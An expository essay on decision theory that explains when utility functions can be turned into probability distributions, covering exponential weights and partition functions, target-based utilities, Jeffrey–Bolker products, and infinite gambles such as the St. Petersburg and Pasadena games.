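# When utilities cannot be normalized into probability distributions

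## Utilities, gambles and probability distributions

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the more a chooser wants that outcome. A probability distribution also gives each outcome a number, but its numbers are never negative and add up to one. The most common way to turn a utility function into a probability distribution is to give each outcome a weight that grows exponentially with its utility, then divide each weight by the total. This fails when the total is infinite, because dividing by infinity cannot produce probabilities that add up to one.

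Infinite or unbounded quantities also cause problems elsewhere in the theory of choice. The St. Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century coin game, has an infinite average payoff although every single payoff is finite. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that it threatens to outweigh every ordinary consideration, however improbable the promise is. Infinite ethics deals with comparing worlds that contain infinitely many people. Whether any of these is the same problem as a utility function with no matching probability distribution depends on which total is infinite, and elementary tools are enough to find out.

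### Expected utility

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, in every respect the chooser cares about. People can seldom pick an outcome directly. They pick an act, and the act produces a gamble, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks gambles by a weighted average, calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability under the gamble and adding the products.

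In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three outcomes keep their order but getting wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free 8, then leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it. The utilities must therefore record how large one gap in preference is compared with another, as well as the order of the outcomes.

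Choices among gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok must then have utility 3/4 if Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff 1, or utility 4 if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on it in 1944. They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if to maximize the expectation of some utility function.

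The preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale. If each utility u in the umbrella table is replaced by 2u + 5, the outcomes that had utilities of 0, 5 and 10 now have 5, 15 and 25. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it has 13, so the advice stays the same. This is because the expectation of 2u + 5 is always twice the expectation of u, plus 5. Any other positive multiplier and any other constant would also preserve the advice, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures on different scales.

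Walking free had twice the utility of carrying the umbrella on the first scale (10 against 5) but not on the second (25 against 15), so "twice as good" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero.

### Turning weights into probabilities

Normalizing a list of non-negative weights means dividing each weight by their total. The weights 1, 2 and 5 add up to 8, so they become the probabilities 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Multiplying every weight by ten gives the same probabilities, because 10, 20 and 50 are in the same proportions. Adding the same amount to every weight does change the probabilities. For example, adding 5 gives 6, 7 and 10, which become roughly 0.26, 0.30 and 0.43.

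Utilities cannot simply be normalized directly because, unlike weights, they have no natural zero. In the umbrella example, the utilities 0, 5 and 10 would become 0, 1/3 and 2/3, while 5, 15 and 25, which express exactly the same preferences, would become 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9. Utilities can also be negative, unlike probabilities. They therefore have to be converted into weights before the division, and the standard choice is the exponential function. *Probabilities, Energy, Boltzmann, and Partition Function* (Toussaint, 2024) presents this conversion in the physical terms of energy and temperature. Whatever the conversion, the weights can be normalized if their total is finite and not zero.

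A gamble and a distribution built from a utility function in this way are both lists of probabilities, but the gamble describes what may happen if the chooser acts in a certain way, while the distribution describes what the chooser wants.

It is often useful to know how far one distribution departs from another over the same outcomes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, then average these logarithms using P's probabilities:

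KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Let Q be a fair coin and let P be a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. The divergence of P from Q is 0.75 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.5), which is 0.304 − 0.173, or about 0.131 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. This equals about 0.189 bits. It is the average amount of evidence that each toss of the biased coin gives for P over Q.

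The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Swapping the two distributions can change the divergence. For example, the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.144.

### Infinitely many outcomes

A finite list of positive weights always has a finite total, but an infinite list may not. An infinite sum converges if its running total settles on a number as the terms are added in order, and diverges otherwise. For example, the running totals of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which settle on 1, so the sum converges. The running total of a divergent sum may grow past every limit, as in 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or alternate forever between 1 and 0, as in 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. A sum can diverge even when its terms shrink toward zero. The running total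 of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also grows past every limit, though very slowly.

So a probability distribution can cover all the whole numbers. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 normalizes them. Equal weights cannot be normalized. If each whole number had the same positive probability, say 0.001, the first 1,001 of them would have a combined probability above one, and with a smaller probability it would just take more numbers to exceed one. If each had probability zero, the probability of getting some whole number would be 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero, but it should be one.

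The second half of this argument relies on countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability. Under this axiom, if the events in a list, even an infinite one, exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that the axiom allows a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, where each point also has probability zero. No list can contain all the points of an interval, so the axiom does not require the probability of the whole interval to equal the sum of the probabilities of its points.

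Cutting the whole numbers off at some large N does not solve the problem. Giving each number up to N probability 1/N produces a valid distribution, but as N grows, each probability shrinks towards zero, so the limit is not a probability distribution.

Bruno de Finetti suggested weakening the axiom so that it covers only finite lists. Each whole number can then have probability zero while the odd numbers together have probability 1/2. But the probabilities of single outcomes no longer determine the probabilities of sets. Two assignments can give the odd numbers the same probability and still give different probabilities to sets that have no stable long-run frequency. Kerkvliet and Meester add a further condition to settle some of those cases. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) also departs from standard probability theory, by defining the chance of each ticket in an infinite fair lottery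 as one divided by an infinite number.

Sums that mix positive and negative terms bring a further complication. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Take the same terms in another order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Merging each positive term with the negative term right after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved, so the total is about 0.347. Rearranging the series can change its total because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. The nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that such a series can be rearranged to reach any total.

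Expected utilities can have this defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek devised in 2004. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player gains 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The probability that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2^n, so the expected utility is the series above. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each n, which someone drops and picks up in a different order. The game is still the same, but adding up the cards from the top may now give a different answer.

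Weights are never negative, so their total is the same in every order of addition, and it is either finite or infinite. An expected utility can also be finite or infinite, but it can instead have no value that is independent of the order of addition.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers from 1 upwards. If outcome n has utility 1 − 1/2^n, the utilities increase with n but always stay between 0 and 1, so the function is bounded. If outcome n has utility n, the function is unbounded, because for any number, some outcome has a higher utility. Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale never makes a bounded function unbounded or an unbounded function bounded.

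No outcome in the unbounded example has infinite utility. The example fits the distinction between potential and actual infinity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) traces to Aristotle. A potential infinity can always be extended but is finite at every stage, while an actual infinity is complete.

A single infinitely good outcome can also make a gamble's expected utility infinite, without a rising sequence. Chen and Rubio (2021), in *Surreal Decisions*, consider a coin flip that yields infinite utility on heads and 10,000 on tails.

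*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives a test for infinite utility in terms of preference. A trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home, if a 1/n chance of the aquarium (and home otherwise) is better than the park for certain, however large n is. Someone could have that preference while considering only these three outcomes. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* (Lehmann 2002) even allows a long and happy life to have infinite utility when nothing is better than it. The ordinary definition of a utility function, which assigns a real number to each outcome, excludes infinite values but allows an unbounded set of finite ones.

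### The St. Petersburg gamble

A gamble can have infinite expected utility even if every outcome has finite utility, as long as the utilities are unbounded. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on flip n. The expected winnings are infinite, although the player wins only two dollars half the time. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and it is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738.

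Gabriel Cramer replied in 1728 that sensible people do not value money in proportion to its amount. If the utility of a sum is its square root, then a version of the game that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on has an expected utility of about 1.7, no more than that of 2.9 coins for certain. This disposes of the game in dollars but not of the problem. Larger prizes can make up for the falling value of money, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, and the modern version therefore states the prizes in utility: with probability 1/2^n, the player receives an outcome of utility 2^n. The expected utility is

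1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Russell and Isaacs reach a similar result without adding up an infinite series. Suppose the game stops after n flips and pays nothing if heads has not appeared by then. This shortened game is worth n. The full gamble always turns out at least as well and sometimes better, so it is worth more than n for every n, and therefore more than any prize it could pay.

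An infinite expectation also fails to distinguish between some different gambles. Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that ordinary summation has only one positive infinity, so the expectation stays the same if every prize doubles or if the player has only a one-half chance of playing at all. Many decision theorists have concluded that rational utilities must be bounded.

An expected utility is a sum over the outcomes of one gamble, whose probabilities are already given. In the St. Petersburg gamble, the probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … sum to one, but the expected utility diverges. Turning a utility function into a distribution requires adding up weights over every possible outcome, and the probabilities exist only if that total is finite. Equal weights on the whole numbers have an infinite total, so there is no distribution with which to take an average. Which utility functions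 give a finite total? When the total is not finite, is the problem the same as that of a gamble with an infinite expectation?

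## Three ways to turn a utility function into a probability distribution

Whether the weights have a finite total depends on how the utilities are turned into weights. The three main methods are exponentiating the utilities, treating them as a cumulative distribution function, and multiplying them by probabilities. The methods give different distributions for the same preferences, and they fail for different utility functions.

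The umbrella example shows the differences. Its outcomes were getting wet (utility 0), staying dry but carrying the umbrella (5), and staying dry without it (10). Dividing these utilities by 5 gives 0, 1 and 2, which express the same preferences and are easier to exponentiate. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 1, while leaving it, with a 0.6 chance of rain, has 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

### Exponential weights

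The exponential method needs two things besides the utility function u. One is a base measure, which gives each outcome x a weight b(x) before utility comes in. The other is the inverse temperature β, a positive number that multiplies the utilities. The probability of x is then

q(x) = b(x) × exp(β × u(x)) / Z(β)

where the partition function Z(β) is the sum of b(x) × exp(β × u(x)) over all outcomes. The distribution q is the preference distribution. The terms come from the physical version of the formula, in which low energy takes the place of high utility.

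If every base weight is 1 and β is 1, the three outcomes have weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each weight by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.09 for getting wet, 0.24 for carrying the umbrella and 0.67 for walking free. Adding the same constant to every utility multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore don't depend on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale, which prevented direct normalization.

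Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, arrive at the exponential from the opposite direction. They start with a system whose behaviour has known probabilities and look for numbers, which they call rewards, that express how desirable each event is to the system. They impose three conditions:

- The reward of an event is a real number.
- Rewards add up. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had coffee. A second coffee can still be worth less than the first, because its reward is conditional on the first.
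- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

Only a logarithm satisfies all of these conditions. More probable events have higher rewards and equally probable events have equal ones, so the reward depends only on the probability p and can be written g(p). Ten independent events of probability 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/1,024 and, because rewards add up, a joint reward of 10 × g(1/2). Three independent events of probability 1/10 have a joint probability of 1/1,000, and four have 1/10,000. Since 1/1,024 lies between these, 10 × g(1/2) must lie between 3 × g(1/10) and 4 × g(1/10), so g(1/2) is between 0.3 and 0.4 times g(1/10). Using a hundred events of probability 1/2 narrows the range to between 0.30 and 0.31, and longer sequences narrow it further around 0.30103, which is log(1/2) divided by log(1/10). The argument works for any two probabilities,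 so the reward must be a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability.

Inverting this relation makes the probability an exponential function of the reward, and the constant is the temperature, 1/β. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, repeat the proof with an additive constant, so that the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and assume finitely many outcomes. Their 2009 paper also converts utilities that are bounded above on an infinite list of outcomes, but the conversion also needs a finite partition function.

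Most of the argument depends on the condition that more probable events are more desirable. Ortega and Braun defend this condition by interpreting behaviour as purposeful, so that an event is more probable because the system wants it more. This interpretation may suit a thermostat or a skilled archer, but a walker can expect rain without wanting it.

The condition also gives odd results for events that combine several outcomes. In the preference distribution above, "getting wet or walking free" has a probability of about 0.76 and walking free alone has 0.67, so the combined event gets the higher reward. No one with the walker's preferences would trade a certain free walk for a gamble between a free walk and a soaking. The derived numbers can match the utilities of single outcomes, but they are not expected utilities of events.

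### Expected utility as code length

Coding theory gives an exact relation between the preference distribution and expected utility. A code represents each outcome by a string of bits. The average string is shortest if an outcome of probability q(x) gets −log2 q(x) bits, so common outcomes get short strings. Morse code likewise uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q".

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, builds the code for the preference distribution, although the world may follow a different one. In the umbrella example, it takes 3.47 bits to encode getting wet, 2.03 to encode carrying the umbrella, and 0.59 to encode staying dry without it. (Encoding many outcomes together makes fractional averages possible.) Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility and also the shorter expected code length: 2.03 bits, compared with 0.6 ×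 3.47 + 0.4 × 0.59 = 2.32 bits for leaving it.

This holds for every gamble if the base weights are all 1. The natural logarithm undoes the exponential, so −ln q(x) equals ln Z(β) − β × u(x). Averaging over the outcomes of a gamble gives

expected code length = ln Z(β) − β × expected utility

in nats. Since ln Z(β) is the same for every gamble, minimizing the expected code length is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Wentworth's example is a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house. In a code for a distribution that makes houses probable, the finished house has a much shorter description than the lumber.

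Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, state the same identity for a finite set of outcomes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the identity in reverse to describe AI systems, defining an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it. Under this definition, a hungry agent shows its goal by giving a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. The problem with the disliked rain applies here too, because an agent may give an outcome a high probability when it expects the outcome but doesn't want it.

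### What preferences leave open

The exponential method still depends on the unit of the utility scale, which preferences do not fix: doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. With equal base weights, the walker's preferences are compatible with all of these distributions:

| β | Wet | Encumbered | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

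The original utilities 0, 5 and 10 also give the β = 5 row when β is 1. Ortega and Braun (2011) note in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* that a very small β spreads the probability evenly over all outcomes and a very large β concentrates it on the best. Every row ranks gambles in the same order by expected code length, so we could not tell from the walker's choices among gambles which row is theirs.

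β can acquire a meaning if the chooser maximizes something other than expected utility. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) considers agents that maximize the expectation of an exponential function of reward, in which the same parameter sets the attitude to risk. Each attitude then comes with its own preference distribution. But two such agents with different parameters also choose differently among gambles, so they have different preferences.

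The base measure is just as arbitrary, because utilities alone don't determine whether walking free should count as one outcome or two. Suppose the walker starts to distinguish walking free on the left side of the street from walking free on the right, without caring which. If all four outcomes have a base weight of 1 and β is 1, their weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 7.39. The probability of walking free rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although the walker's preferences haven't changed. Giving each side of the street a base weight of 1/2 would restore the old figure, but that assumes the original list of three outcomes was the right one.

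Unequal base weights also mean that minimizing expected code length may not maximize expected utility. Suppose the two sides of the street are merged again into one outcome that keeps a base weight of 2. The code lengths are now 0.32 bits for walking free, 2.77 for carrying the umbrella and 4.21 for getting wet. The expected code length is 2.66 bits for leaving the umbrella and 2.77 for taking it, so leaving it minimizes expected code length, even though taking it has the higher expected utility. Replacing −log2 q(x) with −log2(q(x)/b(x)) corrects each length for the base weight.

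Outcomes that form a continuum cannot be listed and counted. If the outcomes are sums of money, weighting every dollar equally differs from weighting every one percent increase equally, and either choice could seem neutral.

With finitely many outcomes, Z(β) is always finite, so β and the base measure affect only the shape of the preference distribution. When there are infinitely many outcomes, they can also determine whether the distribution exists.

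### Matching the preference distribution

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, describes agents roughly as trying to make the world resemble their preference distribution. Someone who maximizes expected utility can seem to be doing the same thing. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), an active inference agent has a goal in the sense that its preference distribution puts more probability on some states than on others. Someone usually has to specify this distribution in advance, because the agents generally cannot learn what they should do. The agent penalizes a course of action by the KL divergence from the distribution of states it predicts to its preference distribution.

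KL divergence is not the same as expected code length. It equals the expected code length minus the entropy of the gamble, which is the average of −ln p(x) under the gamble's own probabilities p and measures how spread out they are. With equal base weights of 1,

KL(p‖q) = ln Z(β) − β × expected utility − entropy

Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing β times expected utility plus entropy. A spread-out gamble gets credit for being spread out.

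The credit changes the decision about the umbrella. Taking it leads to one outcome for certain, so the entropy is zero and the divergence from the preference distribution is 1.41 nats. Leaving it has an entropy of 0.67 nats, which lowers the divergence to 0.93. Someone who minimized the divergence would leave the umbrella at home, although taking it has the higher expected utility. The original utilities of 0, 5 and 10 are five times the ones used here, so they represent the same preferences. With the same β, however, they give divergences of 5.01 for taking the umbrella and 5.33 for leaving it, so the same person would take it.

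The conflict is clearer in an example with two outcomes, whose utilities are 0.001 and 0. One act brings about the better outcome with probability 0.99, and a second does so with probability 0.5, so the first act has the higher expected utility. But with β = 1 and equal base weights, the preference distribution is almost even, at 0.50025 and 0.49975. The second act's divergence from this distribution is near zero, while the first act's is 0.64 nats. Ranking the acts by divergence agrees with ranking them by expected utility only when β is above about 1,300.

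The order of the two distributions also matters. Reversing it means drawing outcomes from the preference distribution and measuring their expected code length in a code built for each act. The expected length is 2.31 nats for the act that nearly guarantees the better outcome and 0.69 nats for the even chance, so minimizing code length again selects the worse act.

Wentworth removes the entropy term by redescribing the outcomes. If the choice is whether to settle something with a coin or a die, the description can include the results of both, whichever one is used. Every option then has the same entropy, so the option with the smallest divergence has the highest expected utility.

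In the umbrella example, it is enough to include the weather in each outcome. Staying dry and encumbered then splits into a rainy and a rainless version, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 if the walker takes the umbrella. Both acts now have an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the preference distribution treats the two kinds of weather evenly, the divergence is 1.43 for taking the umbrella and 1.63 for leaving it. The difference of 0.2 exactly matches the difference in their expected utilities. This restores the equivalence, but only by choosing a description for that purpose. Whether the walker should take an umbrella should not depend on whether the list of outcomes mentions the weather, which the walker cares about only for its effects.

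Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the claim that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. Some supporters of this claim had used the example of a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent has two moves, cannot leave an arm after entering it, and can spend its first move on a cue that reveals where the reward is. The supporters argued that an agent maximizing expected utility would not value the cue. Kuhn replies that such an agent would consult the cue first, because doing so has an expected utility of 1, while guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

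In Kuhn's own example, a paraglider must choose between two mountains. One is 1 kilometre high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.6. The other is 1.5 kilometres high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.4. Failing either climb leaves the paraglider in a chasm at height zero. Exponentiating the heights gives a preference distribution of 0.33 for the lower summit, 0.55 for the higher one and 0.12 for the chasm. Both climbs have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and the same entropy, so the active inference agent is indifferent between them.

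A paraglider who maximizes expected utility can prefer either mountain, depending on the utility function. The lower mountain is worth 0.6 whether utility is the square root or the square of height, but the higher one is worth 0.49 with the square root and 0.9 with the square. The agent in the example is indifferent because its preference distribution came from the heights rather than their utilities.

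Kuhn concludes that the two kinds of agent behave alike only if utility is a positive multiple of reward, plus a constant. Even this is not always enough, because multiplying the utilities by 5 in the umbrella example changed which act had the smaller divergence. Kuhn also derives the divergence criterion from expected utility by limiting how much an agent can deliberate, since the preference distribution is the best choice when departures from the base measure are penalized. This justifies the entropy term, but the agent is no longer simply maximizing expected utility.

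Active inference uses a different formula for agents that observe their state only imperfectly. According to Rosas and colleagues, one part of the formula is the expected logarithm of the preferred probabilities, which agrees with expected utility. Another part rewards actions expected to produce informative observations, and this makes the formula depart from expected utility.

### The chance of reaching a target

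Another method rescales the utilities so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. It needs neither β nor a base measure. In the umbrella example, the three outcomes then have utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. In *Expected Utility without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) interpret each of these numbers as the probability that the outcome is at least as good as a random target.

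The probabilities of the target are the differences between successive utilities. Here the target is either "dry but encumbered" or "dry and free", each with probability 1/2. Getting wet never meets the target, being dry but encumbered meets it half the time, and being dry and free always meets it. Taking the umbrella therefore has a 0.5 chance of meeting the target, and leaving it behind has a 0.4 chance.

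These are the expected utilities on the rescaled axis, and the agreement is general. Let X be the outcome of a gamble with probabilities p(x), let T be the target, and let v(x) be the rescaled utility. Then

sum of p(x) × v(x) = sum of p(x) × Pr(T is no better than x) = Pr(X is at least as good as T)

The last step requires the target to be independent of the gamble. If the target tended to be high whenever the gamble turned out well, the chance of meeting it could differ from the expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use such dependence to represent choices that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

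They suggest that the target could be what the chooser would get by opting out of the decision, a minimum level whose exact position is uncertain, or the prize that someone in the chooser's situation could fairly expect. They admit that none is wholly convincing. Still, the reading gives a simple picture of risk aversion. If carrying the umbrella had a rescaled utility of 0.8, the target would be merely "dry" with probability 0.8, so a cautious choice would usually be good enough. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the equivalence to Leonard Savage's axioms, under which choosers supply their own probabilities for events.

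Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, uses the same mathematics without a target. For a continuous range of outcomes, the slope of the rescaled utility function is never negative and integrates to one, so it behaves like a probability density. Abbas calls it a utility density and treats it purely as a description of preferences. Berhold had rescaled probability distributions into convenient utility functions in 1973, but without drawing this analogy. One use of the analogy is to guess utilities when only the order of the outcomes is known. Abbas assigns equal steps in utility from each outcome to the next, much as one might assign equal probabilities to the faces of an unfamiliar die. This gives the utilities 0, 1/2 and 1 used in the umbrella example.

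Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale doesn't change the target distribution, because the rescaling removes both. Splitting an outcome into two equally good versions doesn't change it either, because there is no step in utility between them. Adding a new best or worst outcome changes the distribution but not the order of the old gambles.

The method works only if the utility function is bounded, because a running total of probabilities has to rise from 0 to 1. Suppose outcome n has utility 1 − 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The steps between successive utilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives a proper target distribution. If outcome n has utility n instead, every step equals 1, and the target would need equal probabilities on infinitely many outcomes, which is impossible. Castagnoli and Li Calzi regard such a target as an improper distribution,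 a shorthand for the proper distributions that result from restricting the prizes to a finite range.

### Probability multiplied by utility

The remaining method combines utilities with the agent's beliefs. It comes from a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, which assigns utilities to events as well as to complete outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that an event's utility depends on both the agent's degrees of belief and the value the agent places on what they ultimately care about. It is the average utility of the outcomes that make up the event, weighted by their probabilities.

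Suppose the walker is as likely to take the umbrella as to leave it. The probabilities are then 0.3 for getting wet, 0.5 for being encumbered and 0.2 for walking free. Multiplying them by the utilities 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 0.5 and 0.4. These products add up across outcomes just as probabilities do, and an event's utility is the sum of its products divided by its probability. Leaving the umbrella means getting wet or walking free, so its utility is (0 + 0.4)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.8, the expected utility from before.

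The products are not usually a probability distribution. Here they add up to 0.9, so dividing each by 0.9 would give a distribution, with 0 for getting wet, 0.56 for being encumbered and 0.44 for walking free. But the utilities −1, 0 and 1 express the same preferences, and their products are −0.3, 0 and 0.2. These add up to −0.1, and dividing by that gives 3, 0 and −2, which cannot be probabilities. In general, the product of probability and utility is only a signed measure, meaning an additive assignment that can take negative values.

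The product is useful because probability and utility can be partly exchanged for each other. Rosas and colleagues describe this exchange, known as a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. For a chosen number c, it multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 + c × u(x), divides the outcome's utility by the same factor, and then normalizes the probabilities. An event with expected utility E now has expected utility E/(1 + cE), which rises with E, so the order of events stays the same.

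With c = 1, the walker's utilities become 0, 1/2 and 2/3, and the probability of getting wet after leaving the umbrella falls from 0.6 to 1/3. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.5 and leaving it 0.44. So a person who expects rain and greatly values walking free ranks these events the same way as a person who expects less rain and values walking free less.

Ordinary expected utility theory does not have this freedom, because it takes the probabilities of its gambles as given. A comment on Demski's *Probability is real, and value is complex* (2018) explains that Jeffrey and Bolker require only preferences that relate to the agent's current beliefs, not preferences over arbitrary gambles. Samet and Schmeidler's *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (2019) connects the two approaches by giving axioms under which conditional expected utility can represent a ranking of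 events.

The factor 1 + c × u(x) must be positive for every outcome. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, only c = 0 guarantees this, so probability can no longer be exchanged for utility. Unbounded utility therefore removes an ambiguity here, although it makes the target distribution impossible.

The exponential method multiplies the walker's probabilities by exp(β × u(x)) and normalizes, which gives a preference distribution whose base measure is the walker's own beliefs. It is not a version of the same exchange, because dividing the utilities by the exponential factor does not preserve their ranking. With β = 1, a certain free walk would be worth 2/7.39 = 0.27 and a certain encumbered one 1/2.72 = 0.37, so the worse outcome would rank higher. The exponential method recovers expected utility by taking a logarithm, and the product method by dividing by probability. Since the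 product method weights outcomes by how likely they are, splitting an outcome has no effect, because the two parts share its probability.

### When each method works

For infinitely many outcomes, each method has its own condition:

- **Exponential:** the partition function must be finite. If the base weights form a probability distribution, the partition function is the exponential moment of utility, the expectation of exp(β × u(x)) under that distribution.
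- **Target:** the utility function must be bounded.
- **Product:** the expected absolute utility, the sum of P(x) × |u(x)|, must be finite.

The product method uses absolute values because the total could otherwise depend on the order of addition, as in the Pasadena game.

None of these conditions guarantees all the others. The table below compares them on outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The exponential method uses equal base weights and β = 1, and the product method gives outcome n a probability of 1/2^n.

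| Utility of outcome n | Exponential | Target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/2^n | fails | works | works |
| n | fails | fails | works |
| −n | works | fails | works |
| −2^n | works | fails | fails |

A bounded utility function satisfies the condition for the product whatever the probabilities. It never satisfies the exponential condition when infinitely many outcomes have equal base weights, because the exponentials all stay above some positive number and their total is infinite. No utility function can have both a preference distribution and a target distribution with those base weights, but every bounded utility function has both when the base weights add up to one.

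## When the partition function diverges

The partition function Z(β), the total weight of all outcomes, can be infinite for two reasons. There may be infinitely many outcomes whose weights do not shrink fast enough, even if no outcome is especially good. A lower temperature can then make the total finite. The utilities may also rise faster than the base weights fall, even if the base weights add up to one. A finite total then requires a higher temperature.

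### Too many outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a base weight of 1, and the chooser is indifferent among them. Every utility is then 0 and every weight is exp(0) = 1 for any β, so Z(β) = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞. Bounded utility therefore does not guarantee a preference distribution, since the sum can diverge even when utility is constant.

An irrelevant detail in the description of the outcomes can make the partition function diverge. Suppose the description of each of the walker's three outcomes also includes a whole number, of any size, that doesn't matter to the walker. Getting wet, carrying the umbrella and walking free now each have infinitely many versions. If each version has a base weight of 1, the total is infinite, even though the walker's preferences haven't changed.

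For the total to be finite, the utilities have to fall along the list, and fall fast enough. Let outcome n have utility −ln n. Its weight is exp(−β × ln n), which equals 1/n^β, so

Z(β) = 1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + 1/4^β + …

The sum 1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + … is the series for the Riemann zeta function. When β is 1, it becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. When β is below 1, every term is at least as large, so the sum also diverges.

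When β is above 1, the total is finite. We can show this by grouping the terms into blocks that start at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The block that starts at 2^k has 2^k terms, and none is larger than 1/2^(kβ), so the block adds at most 2^k/2^(kβ), which is the k-th power of 2^(1−β). Since 2^(1−β) is less than 1, its powers have a finite sum.

| β | Z(β) | Probability of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
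| 3 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 10.58 | 0.09 |
| 1.01 | 100.58 | 0.01 |
| 1 | infinite | no distribution |

As β falls towards 1, the preference distribution spreads more thinly over the list, and at 1 it no longer exists. A model gas devised by the physicist Bernard Julia, whose energy levels are the logarithms of the whole numbers, has the same partition function. Physicists call the temperature at which a partition function becomes infinite a Hagedorn temperature.

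The utility functions −ln n and −2 ln n express the same preferences, because one is twice the other. But at β = 1, the partition function is infinite for −ln n and 1.64 for −2 ln n. The unit of utility therefore determines whether the preference distribution exists, whereas with finitely many outcomes it affected only the distribution's shape.

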